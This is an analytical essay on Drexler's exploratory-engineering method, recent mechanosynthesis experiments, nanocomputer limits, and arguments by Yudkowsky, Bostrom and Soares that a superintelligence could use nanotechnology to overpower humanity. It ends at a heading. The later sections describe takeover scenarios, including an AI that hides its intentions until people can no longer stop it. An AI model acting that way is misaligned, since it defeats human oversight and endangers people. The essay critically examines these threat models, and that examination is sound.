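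Both sides could find something to like in the National Academies review. Drexler quoted its concluding paragraph in a 2010 blog post, which another site reposted as *molecular manufacturing* (2010). That paragraph ends by recommending funding for researchers who can produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory. The Foresight Institute, in *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, called the review "quite good" by the standards of earlier reports from Washington. Drexler can fairly cite the committee as saying that his ideas deserve experiments, but not that his numbers are sound.

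Open Philanthropy looked at the question again in the mid-2010s and found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the people it interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. The investigation was brief and relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. It did not examine the technical arguments in detail, so it is useful evidence of what informed people believed but adds little on whether they were right.

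### Moving atoms

Experimenters had moved single atoms long before any of these reviews. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which bind only weakly to the nickel surface they used. In 1999 two scientists at Cornell University used an electric current to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and release it onto an iron atom. In 2003 a group in Japan came closest to Drexler's proposal by removing silicon atoms from a silicon surface and putting them back using mechanical contact alone. Rintamaki considers the group's paper one of the most important in the field, but describes the following years as something of an experimental dark age.

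That ended in 2025 with work by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, on an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the small current between them. Experimenters often have poor control over how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes it difficult to use for precise chemistry. CBN's researchers instead scatter tall molecules over a silicon sample and mount a second, flat piece of silicon on the moving side. Each molecule serves as a tip with a known structure and as a tool that can add atoms to the flat silicon or remove them. The Canadian government has helped to pay for the work, and Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had studied such tools in theory for more than two decades, helped write the paper.

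*Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Somewhereville, 2025), a page by one of the researchers, describes an early tool that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reported in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (December 2025) that they had pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off silicon by positioning alone, with no voltage or current. Drexler had designed a tool for this operation thirty-three years earlier, in *Nanosystems*.

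Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to build things. Their tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs that grip the sample. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. A transfer takes five steps:

1. The experimenters remove two hydrogen atoms from the build site, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
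2. They raise the voltage to knock the iodine off the tool and expose the carbon.
3. They set the voltage to zero and bring the silicon towards the tool, going 0.05 nm deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. They pull back, and the bond between carbon and germanium breaks.
5. The carbon pair tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The group placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding second pairs to earlier ones. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84 and 97 per cent. If the failures are independent, about 70 per cent of attempts to build the whole structure would succeed.

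On bare silicon, without the hydrogen caps, the same tool did much worse. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The group then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the group used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size.

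| Date | What the experimenters moved | Temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 35 xenon atoms on nickel | 4 K | Rintamaki |
| 1999 | Carbon monoxide onto an iron atom on silver | 13 K | Scott and colleagues |
| 2003 | Silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and back | 78 K | Rintamaki |
| May 2026 | Carbon pairs onto hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Carbon pairs onto bare silicon; silicon atoms out of it | 4 K, and 77 K for removals | Blue and colleagues |

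These results settle part of the old argument. A machine can make chosen chemical bonds by pushing molecules together on a dry surface in a vacuum, which Smalley thought could not work. It can also aim to within 0.1 nm. *Nanosystems* claimed this accuracy at room temperature, but the experiments were far colder. An arm shakes about twice as much at room temperature as at 77 kelvin, and nearly nine times as much as at 4 kelvin, according to the formula for thermal jitter.

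Moriarty was also right to be concerned about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the surrounding atoms rearranged themselves into a new pair. The higher success rate on capped silicon supports his view that a surface without spare bonds is easier to work on.

The experiments also show how hard it is to calculate these reactions in advance. A carbon pair moves to the silicon only if its bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, which were too close to predict which would break. If anything, the values suggested the silicon bond would break first, but in practice the germanium bond nearly always did. To keep failures below one in 10¹⁵ at room temperature, a designer would want an energy difference of about 0.9 electronvolts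 in favour of the transfer. Drexler's method would therefore have rejected this tool, although it works fairly well. Rejecting a tool that works is a safe mistake when setting a lower bound, but the method was of little help in finding the reaction.

Nobody has tested the error rates that matter most for a factory. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, a structure that needs a hundred steps would be built correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Drexler's minimal assembler can tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Even the 163 removals without a failure rule out only error rates above about 2 per cent. To confirm an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ directly, an arm making a million attempts a second would have to run for almost a century without a mistake. The present apparatus is far slower, because the experimenters take a new image after every 0.05 nm step and use a fresh molecule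 for every transfer. Rintamaki lists motors, assemblers and the first object of visible size among the milestones still ahead. None of this contradicts Drexler's bounds, which concern much better machines, but most of them are still supported only by calculation, as they were in 1992.

### The missed dates

In 1993 Drexler told *Wired* magazine that "around 2015" devices would shrink to the size of molecules, and a million of the day's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. Elon University keeps the passage in a database of predictions. The forecast failed badly. Commercial transistors in 2015 were still tens of nanometres across, and a million copies of the fastest computer of 1993 would have outperformed the fastest one of 2015, which filled a hall. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, did no better. Around 2005 Jones quoted its view that a working fabricator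 was plausible within a decade, and called this highly implausible.

Robin Hanson's objection explains why such forecasts do not follow from the designs. On Overcoming Bias, he compares technology to a landscape that people cross on foot. Drexler described a distant valley very well, but seeing it clearly does not bring it closer. Hanson especially criticises the idea that the last stretch of development will go quickly. He says Drexler's only argument for this is that people who already have full nanotechnology could do many things fast. He replies that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day, but this did not allow the first industrial nation to conquer it.

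Hanson's own estimate is no better founded. He guessed in 2013 that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, and without help from AI, his percentages give about 60 to 240 years, and nobody knows how to measure the percentage. The 2006 committee instead calculated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, manufacturers would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. It added that the actual course would depend on many things nobody could predict.

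Drexler used the same kind of reasoning for his 2015 forecast, which he based on "trends in miniaturization". No calculation in *Nanosystems* implies it. If the trend was a poor guide, that doesn't change physical facts such as the stiffness of diamond, and to that extent the failure counts only against Drexler as a forecaster.

But Drexler also told *Wired* that detailed studies already showed "how they can be made". This was a claim about the route, and he based it on the designs. Thirty-three years passed between his hydrogen tool and the first use of a similar one, which is evidence against his claim. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people tried. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility had held the work back, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Moriarty's observation that nobody was trying in 2005 supports Drexler's explanation,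 as does the speed with which a well-funded company got results once it began. But chemists may have stayed away because they could see how hard the work would be.

One weakness of the method is that mistakes can go unnoticed during the long wait before a design is built. Lana's mistake could have gone unnoticed until someone tried to build his ship, and an omission in *Nanosystems* could go unnoticed for just as long. The remedy is to test the parts of a design that can be tested with present tools, as the 2006 committee recommended. For mechanosynthesis, an obvious next test is to repeat the Ottawa reactions at room temperature and count the failures.

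## What does the method show about the hardware a superintelligence could run on?

Drexler first applied his method to machine minds in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book published six years before *Nanosystems*. In a chapter on what people can foresee, he argues that nobody can predict the content of a scientific discovery, because knowing it would mean having already made it. Engineers have an easier task because they rarely need exact values. The designer of a suspension bridge can be unsure of both the stress in a cable and the stress that would break it, as long as the breaking stress is certainly larger. Drexler also cites the Voyager space probes. Before they reached Saturn, scientists used ordinary optics to predict how good the pictures of its rings would be, but they could not predict what the pictures would show.

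Drexler then uses Leonardo da Vinci as a test case. Leonardo drew ball bearings about three centuries before anyone used them. The design relied only on geometry and the law of the lever, which he understood, but it needed harder and more accurate parts than his contemporaries could make. His flying machines could never have worked. Birds proved that flight was possible, but nobody in his time could calculate the forces on a wing. Drexler adds that people can fail to foresee an invention even when they know the principles behind it, as Leonardo did with the mechanical computer.

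### A brain a million times faster

In the book's chapter on thinking machines, Drexler uses brains as proof that such machines are possible, as birds showed Leonardo that flight was possible. He argues that engineers could copy a brain's structure in other materials without understanding how it thinks. To estimate the copy's speed, he compares brains with electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. Drexler took the smaller ratio and concluded that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain. In ten seconds, the device could do as much as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

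The smaller ratio was the right choice for a lower bound, but the estimate also assumes that electronic parts can do everything that matters in a synapse. Drexler called the comparison crude because a synapse is more complicated than a switch and changes as the brain learns. Heat is another difficulty, because a brain runs on about 20 watts, and a copy that ran a million times faster with the same energy per signal would need 20 megawatts, enough for a small town. To show that such a machine could run without melting, Drexler needed a design with numbers for its power and cooling. *Nanosystems* contains one, but for a mechanical computer rather than an electronic one.

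### A computer made of rods

The parts are rods about one nanometre wide, which slide in channels and have knobs on their sides. Where two rods cross at right angles, the position of one determines whether its knob blocks the other. Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods, each of which blocks it when its input is 1. The output rod can then move only if both inputs are 0, which makes a NOR gate. NOR gates alone are enough to build any logical function. A drive mechanism pulls on the output rod through a spring. The rod slides unless it is blocked, in which case the spring stretches and returns most of its energy when the drive relaxes. According to Freitas, one crossing takes up about 16 cubic nanometres, and a rod switches in a tenth of a nanosecond.

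Freitas also points out that electronic devices might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster than rods, since electrons are much lighter than atoms. Drexler chose rods because he could analyse them. In *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who supervised Drexler's thesis, defends the choice. He compares the design to a computer that some of his students made from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and says that even a child could understand it. He worries that in very small circuits electrons "might tunnel all over the place", whereas strongly bonded atoms stay where they are. He also thinks that a designer who ran into trouble could make everything bigger. That would reduce the effect of thermal vibration, but larger rods would be slower and less efficient because they resonate at lower frequencies and need more power.

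Paper designs for mechanical computers have a good record. Charles Babbage designed calculating engines in the nineteenth century but never completed one. Historians built a working Difference Engine in 1991, which proved, as Freitas says, that the design was sound.

The best-known number from *Nanosystems* comes from a sample processor with a million gates and ten thousand registers, which are the parts that store bits. The calculation has four steps:

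1. The processor is a cube 400 nanometres on a side. It carries out about 10⁹ instructions a second and uses about 60 billionths of a watt.
2. Dividing the speed by the power gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, which Drexler rounds down to 10¹⁶.
3. A cooling system can remove about 10⁵ watts from a cubic centimetre.
4. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁵ gives 10²¹ instructions per second in a cubic centimetre, about the size of a sugar cube.

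Heat limits the number of processors here. 10⁵ watts can power 1.7 trillion of them, which would fill only about a tenth of the cube. A full cube would give off nearly a million watts.

The cooling system carries small packages of ice in liquid pentane through channels that branch like blood vessels. Rintamaki reports that the ice makes up 40 per cent of the mixture and that each cubic metre of coolant absorbs 1.2 × 10⁸ joules as the ice melts. Carrying away 10⁵ watts therefore requires more than 0.8 litres of coolant to flow through the sugar cube every second. A refrigerator far larger than the computer must then refreeze the ice outside.

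Rintamaki could not find an explicit calculation of the 10¹⁶ figure in the book and calls it plausible but vague. Freitas's specifications for the sample processor supply the missing step. Friction is a more serious concern. Rintamaki says that later work on nanomechanical computers found sources of friction that Drexler had not counted. If these made each instruction use a hundred times as much energy, the same cooling would support only 10¹⁹ instructions per second. Moving the rods more slowly would recover some of the loss, because the cube has room for more processors.

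Despite the cube's total speed, each processor runs only 10⁹ instructions a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of one core in a present laptop. The cube is fast only on work that a program can divide among more than a trillion processors. If a millionth of the work has to happen in sequence, the cube can be at most a million times faster than a single processor.

### Bostrom's two calculations

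The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed to know how much computing a mind requires, as well as how much a machine can supply. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives two estimates of the human brain's computing power. The higher multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower is from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the nerve tissue in the retina with the computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image. His comparison gives 10¹⁴ operations a second when scaled up to the whole brain.

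Bostrom's 1998 paper extended Moore's law, the trend of steadily doubling computer power, without relying on nanotechnology. It predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between about 2015 and 2024. Both predictions came true, with IBM's Blue Gene/L passing 10¹⁴ in 2005 and its Summit passing 10¹⁷ in 2018. Bostrom trusted the trend for no more than about fifteen years ahead. Beyond that, he wrote, one has to look at what is physically feasible, and a study of feasibility cannot give a date.

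Bostrom took this other approach in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which argues that advanced civilisations might run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. Because future physics might overturn present limits, he wrote that he could set lower bounds "with much greater confidence" by assuming only mechanisms that people already understand, which is how Drexler intended his method to be used. Bostrom's first example is Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second.

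Bostrom's next figure is less secure. It is Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At the efficiency of Drexler's processors, such a computer would use 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. To radiate that power as heat at room temperature, it would need radiators with about three-quarters of the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. Bradbury imagined computers arranged in shells around a star, but nobody has designed such a machine in anything like the detail of *Nanosystems*.

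The simulation argument does not need a planet-sized computer. *Simulation Inferences* quotes Bostrom's estimate that simulating a world would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A million of Drexler's cubes would fit in a cubic metre, excluding their power supply and refrigerators, and would perform 10³⁶ operations in about thirty years. They would use 100 gigawatts, a few per cent of the electricity the world now generates.

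The comparison between one cube and one brain depends heavily on which estimate of the brain is right:

| Computing needed for one brain | Brains one cube could run at normal speed | Power per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | 10 million | 0.01 watts |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 10,000 | 10 watts |

On the higher estimate, the nanocomputer is only about twice as energy-efficient as the brain, and its main advantage is packing so much computing into a small space. A cube that can run 10,000 brains at normal speed can run one brain at most 10,000 times faster, so by the table's figures the claimed million-fold speed-up would take a hundred cubes and ten megawatts.

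Signal speed sets a tighter limit. Freitas puts the speed of mechanical signals at about 10⁴ metres per second, so a signal takes about a millionth of a second to cross the cube. A fast nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain. If the program constantly sends signals from one side to the other, as a brain does, rods alone would make it only about a thousand times faster than a brain. The million-fold figure in *Engines of Creation* depends on electronic links, which Drexler did not analyse in the same detail.

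The claim that a cube could run a brain, like the claim that a cable will hold a bridge, needs a lower bound on capacity and an upper bound on what is required. Drexler's physics supports the lower bound on what the computer can do. The upper bound on what the brain requires comes from neuroscience. Bostrom says that the true value "cannot be much higher" than 10¹⁷, and bets that a simple element can replace a neuron. If a simulation had to follow the chemistry inside each cell, the requirement could be many orders of magnitude higher. The wide margin makes the claim plausible, but the estimate of what the brain requires is now less secure than the engineering.

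### Limits on every computer

Physics also sets upper bounds on computing. Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, says that several firm ones follow from physical principles alone. The best known concerns erasure. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it at 0 in either case. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere, and it ends up as disorder in the surroundings. This releases heat of at least

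E = k_B × T × ln 2

for each bit, where T is the temperature. Frank's value is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. One watt can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second at room temperature, whatever the computer is made of.

Drexler's gates use about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, roughly two hundred times less than this minimum. This does not break the law, because a rod that slides out and back erases nothing. The registers do erase bits, and if all ten thousand did so in every cycle, they would have to give off at least 29 billionths of a watt, nearly half of the processor's total. A program that erased fewer bits could reduce that part, though better bearings could not. Freitas cites a suggestion by Ralph Merkle that nearly reversible operations, which erase very little, would cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. The law therefore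 limits the number of bits erased per watt, but does not set a ceiling of 10¹⁶ instructions per watt.

Running a device at low temperature saves less energy than it seems to, because removing the heat also takes energy. *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules* (Merkle 1989) describes a proposed superconducting device that would use that much energy at 4 kelvin. But pumping heat from 4 kelvin up to room temperature takes at least 74 times as much work as the heat removed, so the total would be at least about 7.5 × 10⁻²³ joules, more than Drexler's figure for a rod gate.

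Other bounds apply to memory and speed. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a region of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the result is about 10⁴² bits. According to IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer of this mass and volume, working at the limits of physics, could perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. It would have to use the energy of its entire mass for the calculation, and nobody has a design for one.

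A litre of Drexler's cubes would carry out 10²⁴ instructions a second. Lloyd counts elementary changes of state, and one instruction can involve up to a million gates, so the Drexler figure to compare with Lloyd's is about 10³⁰. The best possible one-litre computer would perform between 10³⁰ and 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, a range of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

### Present chips

Comparisons with present chips also depend on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 AI chip, draws roughly two kilowatts and has a rated peak of about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but these operations are on four-bit numbers, which have only sixteen possible values. Rintamaki estimates that switching a modern logic gate takes about 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

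| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Rod-logic gate, one cycle | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (minimum) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching a modern electronic gate | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One instruction on Drexler's processor | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One four-bit operation on a 2026 AI chip | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One instruction on a laptop processor | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

Drexler's processor appears several hundred times as efficient as the AI chip when its instructions are compared with the chip's four-bit operations. This understates the difference, because an instruction usually does much more work than a four-bit operation. Compared instruction for instruction with a laptop, his processor is more than a million times as efficient. Compared gate for gate, it is nearly 80,000 times as efficient.

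About 20,000 Rubin chips would perform 10²¹ four-bit operations per second, using some 40 megawatts before cooling, and AI companies already run larger clusters. Four-bit arithmetic is enough for much of the work of running a modern AI system. Reaching 10²¹ therefore doesn't require molecular nanotechnology, although the cube would use about 1/400 of the power and would execute full instructions.

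### The missing program

Drexler's method needs little change to move from nanotechnology to computer hardware, because a computer is still a machine that people design part by part. Whether anyone could build the computer is as uncertain as for Drexler's other machines. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the software does, and it covers every kind of software, since a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Hardware is therefore the most secure use of exploratory engineering in arguments about superintelligence.

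But the result holds for every program, so it can't be used to find an intelligent one. Suppose the cube searched for an intelligent program by brute force and could test one candidate with each instruction. In a year it would test about 3 × 10²⁸ candidates. That is enough to try every program 94 bits long, the length of just under twelve characters of text.

The hardware calculation supports the claim that if a program matched a human engineer, and its work could be divided among many processors, faster hardware would produce work of at least the same quality in much less time. The cube's speed of 10²¹ instructions per second does not show whether speed alone would amount to superintelligence. For example, a bad chess program looks further ahead when it runs faster, but it still evaluates the positions it reaches badly.

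Bostrom wrote in 1998 that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. He expected researchers to get the software by imitating the brain. He doubted that backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing each error back through its connections and adjusting them, would be enough. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Companies now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. He was wrong about the most important training method, although his forecasts of computing power in the same paper were accurate to within a few years.

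In the preface to *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". By the argument of his chapter on foresight, nobody can predict new ideas. His position on machine minds was close to Leonardo's on flight. He could calculate how the rods in his mechanical computer would move, and brains proved that thinking machines were possible, but he had no theory of intelligence that would let him calculate what a given program could do.

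## Does the method show what a superintelligence could build, and how soon?

Suppose somebody finds the missing program, and it outperforms every human scientist and engineer. To gain power over the physical world, it would still have to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of AI, has long argued that such a machine could do this fast enough to overpower humanity. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology. The argument runs:

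1. Physics permits atomically precise machines that copy themselves and outperform anything in biology or industry.
2. A superintelligence could design these machines.
3. It could make them quickly, starting with existing laboratories.
4. A superintelligence would therefore soon have at least the power that these machines would give it.

The words "at least" frame the conclusion as a lower bound. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would choose something other than nanotechnology only if the alternative worked better, but he does not predict which it would choose.

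An early version of the argument appears in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines an AI that thinks much faster than people and learns to design proteins for chosen purposes. Commercial laboratories make the proteins, which form a crude molecular machine. This machine builds better ones until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. He suggests that the process might take about a week. He says he does not know which path would work, but expects the AI to try another if one failed.

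*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, borrows Drexler's vocabulary. Yudkowsky writes that he uses nanotechnology as his example because detailed analysis has found "what definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do. In the next sentence he offers his own "lower-bound model" of how a hostile AI would kill everyone, but here the phrase means something different. Drexler's lower bounds concern how well a machine would work once it existed, whereas Yudkowsky's model covers everything from a program on a computer to the defeat of humanity, including how long this takes.

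Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the argument more general. In his scenario, an AI improves itself until it far surpasses people, hides its intentions while they could still stop it, and then acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, explains that Bostrom credits an AI with a "superpower" in a field, such as technology or economic production, only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. The chapter retells Yudkowsky's example, but Bostrom wants to reach his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means" the AI would use. He adds that a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the AI could succeed.

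Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (summarised in Hiscott 2025). They kept nanotechnology mostly out of the book and discussed it in an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Their "best guess" there is that an early superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, but they say the book's argument doesn't depend on this. In another part of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies in the book's last scenario speculative, but consider it an "easier call" that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics.

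### What physics supports

The supplement starts with living cells, which prove that programmable, self-copying machines are possible and can run on sunlight and common materials. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and many strains copy themselves in less than a day. Its ribosomes follow coded instructions and can build an enormous variety of proteins.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that cells are far from the best possible machines. Natural selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. Suppose five genes help an animal only in combination, and a tenth of the population carries each one. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, so selection will hardly ever favour them. An engineer can make all five changes at once, and can also use stronger materials such as diamond, whose bonds are at least ten times as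 strong as the forces that hold a protein in its folded shape.

Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell illustrates how much a stronger material might add. He conservatively calculated that a tiny shell of diamond or sapphire would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, and designed it to be filled to only 1,000. Even with this hundredfold margin, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares think his exact design might well fail, but expect that some other design would succeed. Their expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a lower bound, because the margin covers only the strength of the shell and not the pumps, sensors and computer that the artificial cell also needs.

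They also describe a case that shows why a pessimistic assumption is safe only for the question it was chosen to answer. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a machine, which was suitably pessimistic for a lower bound. Freitas later used the same assumption to estimate the maximum speed at which self-copying machines could spread. It led him to give his machines heavy shielding, so they copied themselves more slowly than they had to. His other assumptions erred in the opposite direction, so his answer was neither an upper nor a lower bound.

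Jones's objection to using cells as proof still applies. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, points out that nothing in nature proves that complex atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, assess how such manufacturing would affect society, but warn at the outset that it "may not be feasible". Cells are also less precise than the word "machine" suggests. If a ribosome inserts the wrong amino acid once in every 10,000 times, nearly a tenth of proteins with a thousand amino acids will contain a mistake. Cells survive because they tolerate mistakes and replace faulty parts.

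Physics therefore firmly supports soft machines that copy themselves in water, while the case for hard, dry ones still rests mainly on calculation.

The premise that a superintelligence could design such machines is about minds, so Drexler's physics does not bear on it directly. *AGI Ruin* makes the premise easy to accept with the phrase "sufficiently high cognitive powers". If "sufficiently high" means high enough to solve the design problem, the premise is true by definition, but it does not establish whether a particular AI could solve it. An AI could exceed the best humans in every field and still find the problem too hard.

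### A claim about time

Drexler's factory would produce its own mass in about an hour once it was finished and fully supplied with materials and power. That figure doesn't show how soon an AI would have such a factory. A doubling time alone also can't predict actual growth, which depends on supplies. If one bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but bacteria always run out of food first.

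In principle, one can prove that something can happen soon. If a plan would certainly take t days, the fastest possible plan takes no more than t days. But each step would need the same support as any other exploratory design. Yudkowsky's plan doesn't specify the proteins, the crude machine they would form or the better machines that would follow, so its most important parts are, in Jones's phrase, black boxes. Hanson's comparison with a distant valley also applies here.

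The suggested week also leaves almost no time for failed attempts. The fastest laboratories that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008 advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so a week allows only two successive orders. A plan that needed twenty would take two months if every attempt worked, and about four months if half of them failed.

Some versions of the argument allow more time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that people should prepare for. That advice is sound if the technology has even a modest chance of arriving within some years, so it needs much less support than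 a forecast that nanotechnology will take only a week.

Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He did better on protein folding, the problem of predicting the shape a protein's chain of amino acids will fold into. As he recalls in *AGI Ruin*, critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers. In 2020, an AI far short of superintelligence solved much of it.

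### A doubtful detail?

A materials scientist wrote *For FAI*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, to object to the nanotechnology example. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for people. The scientist readily believed that a machine smarter than people would be dangerous, but compared building nanomachines to making Lego models by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Moving atoms means overcoming large energy barriers, and the equations become much harder to solve with each added particle. The scientist thought a superintelligence might be able to do it, but that it might also be impossible.

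The post calls nanotechnology a burdensome detail, one that makes a story more vivid but less probable. If powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and would then have a 20 per cent chance of developing nanotechnology, the chance of both is 10 per cent. The materials scientist thought a clever AI could take over by manipulating people and rigging elections, and worried that talk of nanomachines would put off the physicists the movement wanted to recruit.

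One reply in the discussion was that nanotechnology is only one of perhaps a dozen examples. The reply is logically sound, because a conclusion that can be true in many ways is more probable than any one of them. If an AI had twelve possible methods, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 93 per cent of the time. However, the methods may not be independent. If several require the AI to invent something without many trials, and that is impossible, those methods will all fail.

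The reply also makes the argument less dependent on exploratory engineering. If an AI could take over by manipulating people, the argument does not need *Nanosystems*. But proponents who find the other methods weak and rely on nanotechnology must address how quickly an AI could build it. Yudkowsky and Soares take the first approach in their book, so Drexler's calculations serve mainly to show how far an AI's power might eventually extend.

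Another commenter pointed out that life is self-assembling molecular nanotechnology. A biologist in the discussion agreed, but expected artificial versions to face limits similar to life's. Life builds with a few dozen standard units, makes errors at every stage and spends a lot of energy on repairs. A third participant answered that a jet aircraft does not share the limits of a bird. The comparison shows that engineers can outdo evolution, but people spent decades crashing and rebuilding aircraft before they had jets.

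### What the laboratory added

In 2023 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym reviewed the research behind Yudkowsky's example. Freitas and Merkle had founded a collaboration to build a nanofactory from diamond-like materials. They planned to have working tools, programmable assembly and many tools operating in parallel by 2023, and commercial factories by 2030. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. The reviewer found the calculations competent, but in one study a simulated tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool succeeded every time.

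The only experimental team was Philip Moriarty's. He told the reviewer that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poorly resolved images. To see individual atoms, the team needed a microscope tip with a good atomic structure at its end. On silicon, experimenters can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon after about a year. The theorists had compared many ways of placing carbon on diamond, but their calculations did not show that the experimenters would struggle to see the surface.

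The reviewer estimated that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all, and thought they were unlikely to be made of diamond. The Ottawa experiments on silicon came only three years later, so research has since sped up.

A related objection is that nanomachines have no catalogue of tested parts. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. With nanomachines, somebody would first have to make the parts, see how they behave and work out why the early ones fail, and an AI could not learn the results by reading the internet. Once reliable parts existed, the AI could design larger machines from them by calculation, with much less testing. Experiments would therefore matter most at the beginning, which is the stage that Yudkowsky's week has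 to cover.

### Thinking instead of testing

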